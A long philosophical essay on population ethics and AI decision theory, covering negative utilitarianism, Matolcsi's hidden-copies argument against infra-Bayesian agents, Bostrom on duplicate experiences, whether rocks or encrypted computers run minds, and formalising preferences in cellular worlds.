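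Total utilitarians can rank the empty world above R by comparing totals of 0 and −5, without claiming that anyone is better off in the empty world. They do need R to be bad for the woman who lives it, but a life can be bad for someone without being worse for her than never existing. Broome ranks worlds with different populations using a critical level, so he can consistently hold that the empty world is better than R but better for no one.

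### Emptying a world that has people in it

So far the engineer has only been deciding whether to create someone. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) considers killing people who already exist, using the example of a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we should call this wicked. He added that on the same principle a painless murder benefits its victim by sparing them years of toothache and illness.

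Two of Popper's other principles, tolerating the tolerant and opposing tyranny, might restrain the ruler. Smart answered that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that "there is no long run" after the weapon goes off. Mogensen questions Smart's argument on other grounds, since killing only the human race might leave as much suffering as before, or more, among animals. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be better if every being capable of welfare died out, and that human extinction is desirable only as part of that.

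Knutsson (2019) traces the objection back to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own theory. Knutsson doesn't deny that negative utilitarianism has the implication in principle, but he argues that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, has an implication at least as bad. In one example, a hundred people live in a paradise at +3 each, without suffering, and a machine could painlessly kill them and replace them with a hundred and one people at +3 each. The total would rise from 300 to 303, so the traditional utilitarian must use the machine. The negative utilitarian has no reason either to use it or to refrain. If the newcomers would suffer, the negative utilitarian must refuse, while the traditional utilitarian must still use the machine as long as their happiness is large enough.

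Knutsson also thinks that the reason for killing matters. Killing to prevent something terrible, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, is among the kinds of killing people object to least. Killing to make room for happier people lacks that excuse. This comparison is persuasive against philosophers who reject negative utilitarianism but keep traditional utilitarianism, and Knutsson intends it only for them. Someone who thinks killing innocent people is wrong, whatever its effect on total happiness or suffering, will object to both theories for the same reason.

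More recent critics have looked for cases without any killing. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposes a choice between two futures for the same people. In one, everybody has a century of bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person has a century of torture and everybody else feels neither pleasure nor suffering. If the torture contains five units of suffering and each pinprick contains 0.001, the pinpricks add up to more suffering when there are more than 5,000 people, so the negative utilitarian must choose the torture.

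The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* argues that many suffering-focused views reject the torture because they are lexical, meaning that extreme suffering outweighs any number of pinpricks. It adds that traditional utilitarians face a similar case. In one future, one person is tortured for a century, and everybody else has tiny pains and tiny pleasures that cancel out, with two tiny pleasures left over. In the other, everybody feels nothing for a century and then has one tiny pain. With enough people, the traditional utilitarian must choose the future with torture for the sake of pleasures that nobody would have missed.

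Gustafsson answers that anyone who recoils from this is imagining the pleasures as too faint. The *Reply* objects that he is assuming what he needs to prove, namely that small pleasures can make up for pains. Gustafsson also argues against the lexical views, which imply that a century of pain just below the critical severity for everybody is better than a century of bliss in which one person has one brief pain just above it. Defenders can say that the boundary is real, or that extreme suffering has priority without any sharp boundary. Blurring the boundary weakens the example, but the theory then gives no clear verdict on pains in the blurred region, and a designer writing a loss function would have to assign those pains some number.

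Smart's example is a poor guide to what the engineer should do because it involves using a weapon. Leaving the second universe empty kills nobody, breaks no promise and oppresses nobody. Total utilitarians would condemn Smart's ruler if they expected the future to be good, but they agree with negative utilitarians that R should not run.

### Where a monotone agent would have to stand

Average utilitarianism assigns no value to the empty world, so it can't compare that world with any other. The rest of these theories differ over G, but they all rank a world containing only a life like R below the empty world. The monotone view instead ranks the empty world last or tied for last.

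The critical-level formula can imitate that view if *c* is negative. With a critical level of −5, the empty world and R both get 0, while G and the world with both lives both get 8. The liberal bridge transform produced the same order, ties included, from the original losses. The match depends on no life in this example being worse than R. A life at −6 would again rank below the empty world, so to satisfy the monotonicity principle in general, the critical level would have to be at least as low as the worst possible life. A negative critical level also treats promoting happiness as fundamentally more important than relieving suffering, and Mogensen knows of nobody who holds that view. If the level were low enough for monotonicity, adding a life would never make the world worse, however agonising that life was.

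## Whether hidden copies cancel the badness of suffering

If the critical level is low enough for monotonicity, agony counts as better than nothing. The critical essay *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives another argument that leads to the same choices even if agony is bad. The argument requires only a pessimistic agent and a fairly common view about copies. LessWrong's forum index *Infra-Bayesianism* attributes the essay to David Matolcsi and dates it to 26 April 2023.

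Matolcsi imagines offering an infra-Bayesian agent a deal. If it creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. He argues that the agent will accept:

1. The agent assumes the worst about every part of the universe it has no information about, such as the inside of quarks.
2. Nothing it knows rules out exact copies of this victim in those places, suffering in exactly this way, so it assumes that there are vast numbers of them.
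3. The badness of identical suffering grows more slowly than the number of copies, so one more victim adds almost nothing.
4. Hidden ice creams would be good news, so the agent assumes that there are none, and the child's ice cream counts in full.
5. The ice cream therefore outweighs the torture.

The same argument applies to any other suffering, so the agent acts as if no event had negative value. The argument doesn't use the bridge transform or require the agent to be a physicalist. Matolcsi concludes that the problem is with infra-Bayesianism more generally.

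### The cost of one more victim

Suppose *n* identical centuries of torture have a badness of 10√*n*, and the ice cream is worth 1. If there are no hidden copies, the torture costs 10 and the agent refuses. If there are already 10¹² hidden copies, one more adds

10√(10¹² + 1) − 10√(10¹²) ≈ 0.000005

and the agent accepts. It doesn't take a trillion copies to change its mind. With 25 hidden copies, the next victim adds 10(√26 − √25), or about 0.99, which is already less than the ice cream is worth.

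Besides slow growth by the square root, Matolcsi also allows badness to grow with the logarithm of the number of copies, or not to grow with further copies.

| Badness of *n* identical victims | The first victim adds | One more adds, after 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10, however many there are | 10 | 0 |
| 10 log₂(1 + *n*) | 10 | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10√*n* | 10 | about 0.000005 |
| 10*n* | 10 | 10 |

Kosoy and Appel's theory follows the rule in the top row, because α records only whether a universe runs a program. The bottom row is *linear* counting, and the others are *sublinear*. A milder discount would block the argument. For example, if every further copy were at least half as bad as the first, the next victim would always make the world worse by at least 5.

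Sublinear counting doesn't lead to the strange choice by itself. Suppose the agent expects a trillion hidden copies of the child enjoying the ice cream as well as a trillion of the torture, and discounts both in the same way. One more ice cream then raises the agent's utility by about 0.0000005, and one more victim lowers it by about 0.000005. The torture still matters ten times as much, so the agent refuses, as it did when there were no copies. Matolcsi makes this point about ordinary agents in a very large universe. He sees no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so he would still avoid the torture.

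Under the square-root rule, though, even an ordinary agent accepts the deal if it thinks the torture has more than a hundred times as many copies as the ice cream. Someone who counts this way and has good evidence that the universe contains mostly suffering will care very little about adding more suffering.

### Limiting what might be hidden

Kosoy's reply challenges the assumption that anything might be simulated somewhere. This assumption is part of the 2021 theory, but infra-Bayesian agents in general don't have to make it. If an agent knew a law that allowed at most 24 hidden copies of any victim, the loss from the next victim would be slightly more than 1 under the square-root rule, and the agent would refuse. If further copies add nothing, the agent would refuse only if the law ruled out even one hidden copy.

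Such a law would have to cover places nobody has examined, and it's hard to see what evidence could establish it. The conservative bridge transform removes the hidden victims by assumption, regardless of how the agent counts copies, but it does not preserve refinement.

An agent could also assign a probability to the existence of hidden copies. Let *p* be the probability that there are none, and suppose that otherwise there are a trillion victims and no extra ice creams. Adding a victim then has an expected disutility of about 10*p*, so the agent refuses whenever *p* is above 10%, even if it thinks hidden torture is nearly 90% likely.

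*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* discusses hypotheses on which the universe contains so many copies of the agent that everything happens whatever it does. These usually have little influence on the agent's decisions, because its choice hardly changes the loss under them. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to a universe that already runs every possible experience, and further copies add nothing. Its decision then depends on the remaining 1%, so the torture lowers expected utility by 0.1 and the ice cream raises it by 0.01. Hidden copies cancel the badness of the torture when the agent's pessimism means that every hypothesis it considers already contains victims but not ice creams.

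### Measuring pessimism from another point

One commenter on Matolcsi's essay would keep a form of pessimism but change what the agent is pessimistic about. The commenter gives three reasons why pessimism is usually sensible. Mistakes about how the world works tend to spoil plans. The option that looks best to an agent is often one it has overestimated. Most everyday surroundings, such as cities and human bodies, are already so well arranged that random changes make them worse.

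These reasons apply only when things are better than they would be after enough random disturbance. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average. Someone who deliberately chooses wrong answers scores 0%, and changing some of those answers at random would raise the score. The commenter thinks worlds built to cause suffering are like the deliberately failed test. Randomly disrupting such a world would probably improve it, but an agent that always expects the worst would expect the disruption to make it worse.

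The proposal, which the commenter calls Meso-Bayesianism, is to set utility at zero for the state that random disturbance leads to, and to assume that unknown forces pull utility towards zero. If we disturb a populated planet for long enough, we get a wasteland, which is an empty world if we consider only minds. The agent would therefore expect to find neither value nor torture inside quarks. The new victim would reduce utility by the full 10, so the agent would refuse the deal.

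This would bring back net-negative worlds, but the agent would lose the guaranteed lower bound that comes from planning for the worst. Suppose one option has a utility between −10 and −1, and another has a utility of exactly −2. A standard infra-Bayesian agent chooses the second. If unknown forces pull utility towards zero, the agent values the first option at −1, its best case, so it chooses that option and may end up with −10. It also assigns 0 to every option whose range includes zero, so it can't distinguish a range of −5 to 100 from a range of −100 to 5. The commenter says they don't know how the change would affect the theory's proofs.

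The agent would also need to know which state has zero utility. In ordinary utility theory the zero point is a convention, but here moving it changes the agent's choices. This is a problem for an AI that has to learn what people value. The LessWrong question *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning* points out that such an AI starts out very uncertain about the utility function. It would therefore also be uncertain about which outcomes to treat as the worst.

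### Whether a second copy adds any pain

The remaining way to resist the argument is to deny that each extra copy adds less badness than the last. Matolcsi defends this discount with a series of cases. Running a perfect simulation of a tortured person on two computers doesn't seem twice as bad to him as running it on one. A single computer might do every step of the program twice as a check. It would then be running two instances in parallel, but it's hard to believe that the checking doubles the pain. He also considers a computer with wider wires.

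These cases may not belong together. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer *Duplication* and the second *Unification*, and he defends Duplication. To find out when the second experience appears, he imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, and splits it in stages:

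1. Current flows through each wire as usual.
2. We imagine a plane along the length of each wire, placed so that no current happens to cross it.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into that plane.
4. We pull the two halves far apart and give each its own power.

If Duplication is true, there is one experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a plane can't create an experience, and neither can moving apart two machines that already work independently. So the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Until then, current would flow around a blockage in the upper half of a wire by going through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves would run independently and would compute different things if given different inputs.

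On this account, widening a computer's wires does not add a victim. Doubling every component does not add one either if the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair, because a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience and the two halves of the machine can never diverge. A computer that does each step twice and compares the answers seems to be a machine of this kind, so it contains one victim, as Matolcsi thought. But two separate computers contain two victims, so the self-checking computer gives us no reason to discount the suffering in the second separate computer.

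If the machine compared its answers only once, after a hundred years, Bostrom's account would seem to imply two hundred years of pain. If the two halves separated for less time, only the experience during that time would occur twice.

Bostrom considers a computer whose components follow the program only with a certain probability but happen to get every step right. The experience can't plausibly vanish at some exact level of unreliability, so he suggests that such a run might contain a fraction of an experience, say 0.85. The pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two people suffer equally. Under linear counting, if one full experience has a badness of 10, that run would have a badness of 8.5.

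The splitting argument also has an uncomfortable result for Duplication, which implies that the insulation doubles the amount of pain even though it blocks a path that no current was taking. A defender of Unification can reasonably ask how a sheet that changes no event in either half could double the pain.

Bostrom argues against Unification by imagining that a brain in severe pain is copied. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so suffering is no reason to object to making it. He finds it implausible that torture becomes less wrong because the same brain state exists somewhere else. If the universe is infinite, as he thought the cosmological evidence suggested, then chance produces every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent an experience. As in Matolcsi's case, there are hidden victims, but they are in distant galaxies instead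 of inside quarks, and there are hidden pleasures too.

In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, a participant named Bruno called this last argument wishful thinking. He thought ethics survives even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. An inconvenient result for ethics isn't normally evidence about how many of something there are. But Bostrom argues that the question here gets part of its meaning from its consequences for ethics and for what we can know, so those consequences are legitimate evidence.

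His argument about knowledge is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on moral views. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers will measure 2.7 and others 3.1, whatever the true temperature is. We can still trust our measurement because, if the true figure is 2.7, far more observers measure 2.7 than 3.1. But if identical experiences count as one, each possible experience of reading 2.7 or 3.1 counts only once, and there are presumably as many of one kind as of the other. Our measurement would then be no evidence of the true temperature.

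Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. In Zuboff's thought experiment, two identical brains lie on an operating table, and a surgeon gradually swaps their parts until all the matter has changed sides. If you are one of the brains, you never seem to move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this may be a puzzle about who you are, but that each brain has its own experience throughout.

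### Whether more pain has to be worse in proportion

Even if Duplication is true, total badness may grow more slowly than the number of experiences. A trillion separate pains, for example, could be less than a trillion times as bad as one.

In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a theory of this kind, which he developed with Christian Tarsney. On this theory, a life adds less value when many similar lives already exist, and the value of adding near-duplicates approaches a ceiling. Forethought, which published the draft, presents "monoculture" as one of the problems that motivate the theory. The problem is that, on many other theories, no use of a fixed stock of resources is better than filling the universe with identical replicas of a few very happy beings, and many people find that future disappointing.

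The theory doesn't rely on Unification. If Unification is true, an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy in which one background object has a different colour adds almost the full value of the original. MacAskill thinks both copies should add almost as much as the first life, and that further copies of either kind should add gradually less. If the same discount applied to suffering, Matolcsi's hidden victims would only need to be similar copies, not exact ones.

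Whether variety should matter for suffering is less clear. Several readers found it implausible that a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated, if the total suffering is the same. MacAskill has a weak intuition that variety makes it worse, but treats the question as open. He suggests that the theory could recognise many types of good experience but only one type of bad, so that variety would make no difference to how bad suffering is.

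If that single type also has a ceiling, the result is worse for the new victim, because hidden suffering of any kind would count towards it. A pessimistic agent could then treat his torture as barely making the world worse, even without imagining anybody who resembles him. MacAskill concedes in *The Saturation View* that some of the theory's implications in very bad worlds are "hard to stomach", though he thinks any theory that avoids fanaticism (letting tiny chances of enormous stakes decide everything) will have similar ones. A reader noticed that if animals' lives resemble one another more than human lives do, the suffering in factory farms would matter less than people usually suppose.

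The main argument for discounting copies of good experiences compares a universe with a single life. Most people offered a very long life would choose a range of wonderful experiences over their best moment repeated throughout, even if they could never get bored. MacAskill thinks that if the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, we should choose the same way for the universe.

One reader answered that people get tired of a film because they remember it, so someone who forgot it each time would enjoy the twentieth viewing as much as the first. The reader would choose the better experience every time, and said that learning of a clone who had already had an identical good experience wouldn't make the experience any less good. A reader of Forethought's newsletter also thought that, from the point of view of the universe, a new happy person is welcome however many similar ones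 exist. That reader asked why there should be a ceiling, since a logarithm gives diminishing returns without one.

Elliott Thornley raised a different objection, that replacing identical happy lives with varied ones can make someone worse off and no one better off. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks variety can be valuable even when it benefits no one, as some people think art or the natural world can be.

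The comparison with a single life is much less persuasive for pain. Suppose someone faces a thousand identical migraines and forgets each one when it ends. It would be strange to tell them that the last migraine hardly matters because it is exactly like the others. Repetition can make a life full of pleasures disappointing, but it doesn't seem to make pain easier to accept. A person could therefore give identical happy lives diminishing value and still count every victim in full, which would be enough to reject the discount in Matolcsi's argument.

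Discounting happy copies also creates a problem. Another commenter under Matolcsi's essay describes a planner that first creates every kind of excellent life, then creates slightly worse lives because they are new, and then still worse ones. Matolcsi, who evidently wrote the reply, prefers this to a universe of identical beings. He acknowledges that some people might suffer so that others could have new kinds of good experiences, but hopes that a large enough penalty for suffering would prevent lives that are very bad overall.

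### When every victim counts in full

Matolcsi thinks that linear counting would fix the problem, although infra-Bayesian physicalism would need reworking because it doesn't count repeated runs. If *n* victims have a badness of 10*n*, a new victim adds 10 to the badness even if a trillion already exist, so the agent gives up the ice cream.

Whether hidden copies cancel the badness of suffering depends on what limits the number of copies. Suppose the agent knows that there are at most 10¹² of them. If it refuses the deal, the worst total badness is 10 × 10¹². If it accepts, the worst total is 10 × (10¹² + 1), so the agent refuses to avoid the extra 10.

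Now suppose the agent knows only that the universe can hold at most 10¹² victims. If it refuses the ice cream, all of them might be hidden. If it accepts, the new victim takes one of the places, which leaves room for at most 10¹² − 1 hidden victims. The worst total is 10¹² either way, so the agent takes the ice cream even though it counts every victim in full. A version of the 2021 theory that counted copies would probably have this problem, because the liberal transform always allows for more computation than the agent has found. If nothing limits the number of victims, the worst total is infinite whatever the agent does, so it can't be used to rank the options.

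### What has to go

An agent that keeps net-negative worlds has to reject at least one premise of Matolcsi's argument.

| Position | What it rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | planning for the worst about what nobody has seen | the agent needs a probability for hidden suffering |
| The 2025 revision | that any program might be running unless something rules it out | refinement can raise the worst expected loss |
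| Re-centred pessimism | that the worst case is the one with the lowest utility | the guaranteed lower bound |
| Linear counting | that further victims add less and less | it works only with a separate limit on hidden victims |

Total utilitarians who count each copy as another person reject the discount because they add up welfare. Bostrom's Duplication supports treating copies as separate people but doesn't commit anyone to linear counting. MacAskill can discount suffering and still hold that some worlds are net-negative, because he doesn't require an agent to assume that unseen places are full of victims. Every premise holds for Kosoy and Appel's 2021 agent, so it has no net-negative worlds.

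Counting every victim in full is the most natural response to the torture, but it is the least dependable, because an agent that expects the universe to be full of victims anyway will still accept the ice cream. The other three responses change what the agent assumes about places it hasn't seen, and they work even if a second copy of the victim adds no pain.

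## What counts as running a mind, and what follows for moral status

Every response to Matolcsi's argument assumes that a place either contains a suffering victim or doesn't. Some philosophers doubt that there is a fact about this if minds are computations, because they think that which programs a physical object runs depends on how somebody chooses to describe it. If they are right, empty worlds are much rarer than they seemed.

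### Whether a rock runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program that takes no input. Suppose a program multiplies 7 by 9 by adding nines, passing through the states 9, 18, 27, 36, 45, 54 and 63. A rock's atoms never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over seven seconds the rock is in a new physical state each second. If we label the first state "9", the second "18", and so on up to "63", the rock has gone through the right states in the right order and ended with the right answer. The same method works for any other program without input, and for any object that lasts long enough. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), arguing that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movement matches the structure of WordStar,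 an early word processor.

Putnam and Searle both used this as an objection to the idea that minds are computations. Someone who accepts their argument but keeps the idea gets the strange result that a rock runs both R and G. A galaxy of dead rock, which counted as an empty world before, now contains both lives, and the agent from the original table gives it −2. The agent gives every other universe with matter −2 as well, including the one with the engineer's computer. Only a world without matter would be empty, and the engineer could not make a universe with matter any better or worse.

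David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that running a program also depends on what a system would have done in other circumstances. If someone had typed 8 × 9 into a calculator, it would have shown 72. The rock's seven labels cover only the states it went through, so we couldn't use them to predict what would have come next if it had started in a different state. Chalmers therefore requires that, for every state the program could be in, the matching physical state would reliably lead to the right successor.

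Chalmers saw that this isn't quite enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock that keeps ticking whatever happens around it, and a dial that someone can set to different starting positions. Each combination of a dial setting and a clock reading is a physical state, and we can label these states to match every possible run of a program that takes no input. R is such a program if nothing from outside reaches the simulated person. Chalmers therefore also requires the parts of the program's state to match separate parts of the machine. If the program simulates a brain with a hundred on-off neurons, each neuron needs its own physical counterpart, and these counterparts must affect one another as the program specifies. The engineer's computer meets this condition, but a rock with a clock and a dial doesn't.

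One objection is that pain shouldn't depend on events that never happen. If we removed from the computer every circuit that would matter only in states the simulation never enters, the machine would go through the same century as before but would no longer pass Chalmers's test. It would be odd if removing idle circuits ended the agony, just as it was odd that an idle sheet of insulation could double it. But it would be even odder if every rock were in agony, which follows without some requirement of this kind.

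Another reply limits which interpretations count. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) credits Jeff Buechner with restricting them to computationally realistic ones, so that nobody can interpret a rock as solving a problem that no computer can solve. The multiplication example suggests why this restriction is attractive. Whoever labelled the rock had to count up in nines first, so the labeller did the arithmetic and the rock contributed only seven distinguishable moments.

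### Whether the physicalist test is objective

Kosoy and Appel's test also uses a counterfactual, but it varies the mathematics instead of the machine. The rock would have sat there whatever the product of 7 and 9 was, so it doesn't run the multiplication. Renaming its seven states makes no difference, because the same tables of results remain compatible with its history.

A more contrived description can still cause trouble. Suppose a stone is always green, and some program returns either 0 or 1. We describe the stone as "matching" if the program returns 0 and "clashing" if it returns 1. The stone's state, described this way, depends on the program's result, so both bridge transforms imply that the world runs the program. The definitions allow this, since each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms. The agent's preference for simple hypotheses protects the theory, because describing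 a stone in terms of R's result would mean including R's code, making the description enormously longer.

Kosoy and Appel themselves raised another doubt about their test. Under it, a hypothesis that is certain of a program's result always implies that the world runs the program, whatever the physics. But a hypothesis seems to be only what one agent believes, so whether the world runs a program would depend on which agent's beliefs are used.

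Suppose two engineers have the same preferences. One knows only that R's life is painful, while the other has memorised R's exact and complete result. For the first engineer, the universe without the computer doesn't run R and is five units better than the universe with it. For the second, both universes run R, so starting the computer makes nothing worse.

Kosoy and Appel answer that the second engineer is also part of the physical world. Her memory would have been different if R's result had been different, so reality as a whole runs R, and her colleague has to agree once he learns what she knows. More generally, if one agent knows that another is a rational physicalist, it must accept that the world runs every computation whose result the other will learn. They conclude that there may be an objective fact about which computations are running after all, and they hope for a theorem showing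 that physicalist agents must agree. They want this partly because an AI and its user cannot be minimising the same loss if they disagree about what is running.

The answer makes the two engineers agree, but it uncomfortably implies that R counts as running once an exact record of its result exists anywhere, even in someone's memory, and that starting the computer then adds nothing. Perhaps nobody could get such a record without running the simulation, in which case the harm has already been done once, but it is much less obvious that running it again is harmless.

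### A mind whose key is lost

Encryption is a good test case because it hides what a computer is doing without stopping the computation. According to the Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023), conventional encryption protects the confidentiality of stored or transmitted data. Homomorphic encryption also lets a computer work on the data while they are still encrypted.

A toy version needs only addition. Someone wants to add 20 and 30 on a computer they don't trust, so they pick a secret key, 1,000, and add it to both numbers. The computer receives 1,020 and 1,030 and returns 2,050. The person subtracts the key twice and gets 50, and the computer never handles 20, 30 or 50. *Fully* homomorphic encryption works for any program and is far more secure, so in principle a computer could run R this way.

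Scott Aaronson asked in a talk whether an encrypted simulation with a lost key would be conscious, as *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* reports. Jessicata thinks it probably would be. The argument assumes that ordinary digital computers can be conscious, and then changes the situation in stages:

1. The key is next to the computer, so anyone can decrypt the output and get everything that an unencrypted run would have produced. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers in order to get their work without anyone experiencing it. The work might include writing papers about consciousness, and it is hard to believe that no consciousness went into them.
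2. Somebody moves the key away, a centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year from the computer. No single centimetre could plausibly end an experience, especially if moving the key back would restore it.
3. Somebody destroys the distant key. The mind can't detect this, and its behaviour doesn't change, so its experience shouldn't depend on it.

A person who rejects the last stage would apparently have to say that the consciousness stopped when the key was destroyed and would start again if someone later guessed the key.

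If the encryption is secure, which nobody has proved, even an observer who knew the state of every particle could not work out in any feasible time what this mind believes. Yet the mind knows what it believes, and it might know the solution to a mathematical problem that nobody outside can solve. Jessicata describes three possible responses to this puzzle: minds have contents that nobody could efficiently work out from the whole of reality, reality has more computing power than physics does, or reality contains higher-level information in addition to the physical facts. Jessicata leans towards one of the last two, both of which contradict strict physicalism.

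J Bostock, in a comment on the post, finds the first response the most intuitive and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. This seems right, since a large number's digits determine its prime factors even when finding them would take impractically long, and nobody concludes that the factors must exist somewhere beyond the number. Likewise, the engineer's question of whether R is suffering may have an answer even if no one can find it.

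Encryption creates a problem for Buechner's way of excluding the rock. Interpreting the encrypted computer as running R without the key takes an unrealistic amount of computation, just as interpreting the rock that way does. If we exclude every interpretation that is too hard to find, then destroying the key ends the pain. It would be better to exclude interpretations that are too long to write down. A short key is enough to decode the whole encrypted century, even if nobody has it, while any labelling that turns a rock's movements into R would presumably have to spell out the century moment by moment. The encrypted computer also seems to meet Chalmers's requirement, because each encrypted part still responds to the others as its counterpart in the original program would.

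Kosoy and Appel's test depends on the complete physical history, including the key if one ever existed. Given the key and the encrypted output, R can have only one result. The history therefore rules out every other result, so the world runs R, even if the key is later destroyed.

Jessicata also mentions a stranger possibility, in which the encrypted computer happens to start in a suitable random state and no key has ever existed. An agent that can't work out the key can then imagine the same encrypted output with a different result for R. Its α contains both results, so it concludes that the world doesn't run R. An agent with enough computing power to find the key would conclude that the world does. This raises the worry about objectivity again, because the two agents disagree about whether somebody is in agony.

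In the toy scheme, the computer added 1,020 and 1,030, which decodes as 20 + 30 if the key is 1,000 and as 10 + 20 if the key is 1,010. If a run could similarly decode as R with one key and as G with another, the engineer would not know whether to stop it. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified version of fully homomorphic encryption to argue that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular typical human being. If so, uploading someone's mind to a computer would not, in general, produce a consciousness like theirs.

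Double readings are extremely unlikely when the key is much shorter than the data, so they would not support such a sweeping conclusion on their own. A key of 10,000 bits allows at most 2¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ readings of a file, while a megabyte can take about 2⁸’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰ forms. Almost every wrong key will therefore turn a century of pain into gibberish rather than a pleasant life.

### Finding beings in a grid of cells

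So far we have known which program to look for, as a physicalist agent does when it looks for itself. An engineer who wants to know whether a universe contains beings that suffer has no source code to search for, and has to identify those beings and their interests from a physical description alone.

Preference utilitarians want to satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and economists who formalise this idea usually start with a list of people and a utility function for each. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) instead starts with a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, as in the Game of Life. A *structure* is any pattern on a finite set of cells at a given time. Nothing in the grid marks some structures as agents, so he considers all of them.

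For each structure *s* and each utility function *u* over complete histories of the grid, he asks how plausible it is that somebody chose *s* in order to maximise *u*. Bayes' theorem gives

P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) · P(*u*) / P(*s*)

The term P(*s* | *u*) is high when *s* is good at bringing about what *u* favours and few other structures are as good. Entropy increases in most environments whatever they contain, so its increase is poor evidence that a particular structure's utility function favours it. P(*u*) is lower for complicated utility functions, which penalises those contrived to suit a particular structure.

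Suppose there are only two candidates for some pattern: it wants to keep itself intact, with a prior probability of 0.01, or it wants nothing, with 0.99. Someone who wanted a self-preserving pattern would choose this one with probability 0.1, and someone with no aim would choose it with probability 0.0001. The posterior probability that the pattern wants to preserve itself is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.91

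If so many other patterns preserved themselves equally well that the 0.1 fell to 0.0002, the posterior would be only about 0.02.

A structure's welfare is the utility of the actual history *h* under each possible utility function, weighted by these probabilities:

*U* = Σ P(*u* | *s*) · *u*(*h*)

The value of the world is the sum of this over every structure at every time.

Each step depends on a choice that the physical facts don't determine. Oesterheld says that the prior probabilities are ultimately subjective, and that P(*s* | *u*) depends on what counts as a rational choice, which decision theorists dispute. The functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but the second counts twice as much in the sum. The sum can also be infinite, or depend on the order of its terms. Oesterheld thinks that there is nothing there except the pattern, so the 0.91 is the weight that preference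 gets, not the probability of a hidden fact about the pattern's true preferences.

On this approach, there is no sharp line between empty and inhabited worlds. Ordinary debris gets most of its weight from constant utility functions, which assign the same number to every history, and Oesterheld treats these as irrelevant to decisions. Ignoring them seems safe as long as the same structures exist whatever we choose, but it isn't safe when we are choosing whether a being will exist.

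Oesterheld suggests that utilities between 0 and 1 might be especially suitable because they avoid infinite values. Suppose a patch of dead cells has a constant utility of *c*, and the engineer can replace it with a being whose utility is only 0.1 because the world badly frustrates its preferences. Ignoring effects on other structures, total utility changes by 0.1 − *c*. Creating the being improves the world by 0.1 if *c* is 0, but makes it worse by 0.4 if *c* is 0.5. So even if we could detect every being and every preference, we would still have to decide what utility to assign to a patch with no being in it.

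### Three claims about a being

Suppose the engineer's computer is running a mind that has interests. Saying that this mind has moral status means that her interests count for their own sake. It is a separate claim that her existence makes the world better, and a third that ending it could be an improvement.

Total utilitarians think R's existence makes the world worse because they accept that her interests count. They also think that switching the computer off halfway would be an improvement, provided the second fifty years would be as bad as the first. It doesn't follow that the engineer may switch it off, because R might want to go on living, and many people think that such a wish can make killing wrong even when the world would contain more welfare afterwards. Similarly, if somebody discovers a planet-sized encrypted computer, replacing it with one known to run happy lives might increase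 total welfare, but the unknown inhabitants' interest in continuing to exist would still count against doing so.

A monotone agent connects these claims differently. The table uses the losses that the 2021 agent acts on.

| What the agent does | Loss before | Loss after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces R with G | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Adds G to a world with R | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Creates R in the empty world | 5 | 5 | 0 |
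| Adds R to a world with G | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses the empty world over R | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The agent would give up a lot to get G instead of R, but it wouldn't give up anything to prevent R when the alternative is the empty world. Other monotone loss functions can make R better than the empty world, but no monotone loss function can make it worse. For example, if the empty world had a loss of 6, creating R would be a gain of 1.

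The agent also can't have a reason to cut R's life short for R's sake. A world that runs the whole century runs everything that a world with only the first fifty years runs, so letting her life continue is never worse. The agent can still have a reason to give her a painkiller, because her life with the painkiller is a different program, which the agent can prefer to R.

Suffering therefore counts against R in comparison with better lives, but never in comparison with non-existence. This almost reverses Benatar's asymmetry, because here the absence of pain has no value unless something better replaces the pain.

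R can have moral status for a monotone agent, because the agent can care a great deal, for her own sake, about how well she lives. But interests in never having lived or in dying sooner can't affect the agent's choices, and those may be the most important interests R has.

### A program that may not be a mind

The engineer may not know whether a program is a mind at all. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that running some program creates a mind with a welfare of −5, and a probability of 0.8 that it creates nobody. For a total utilitarian who maximises expected value, running it has an expected value of

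0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1

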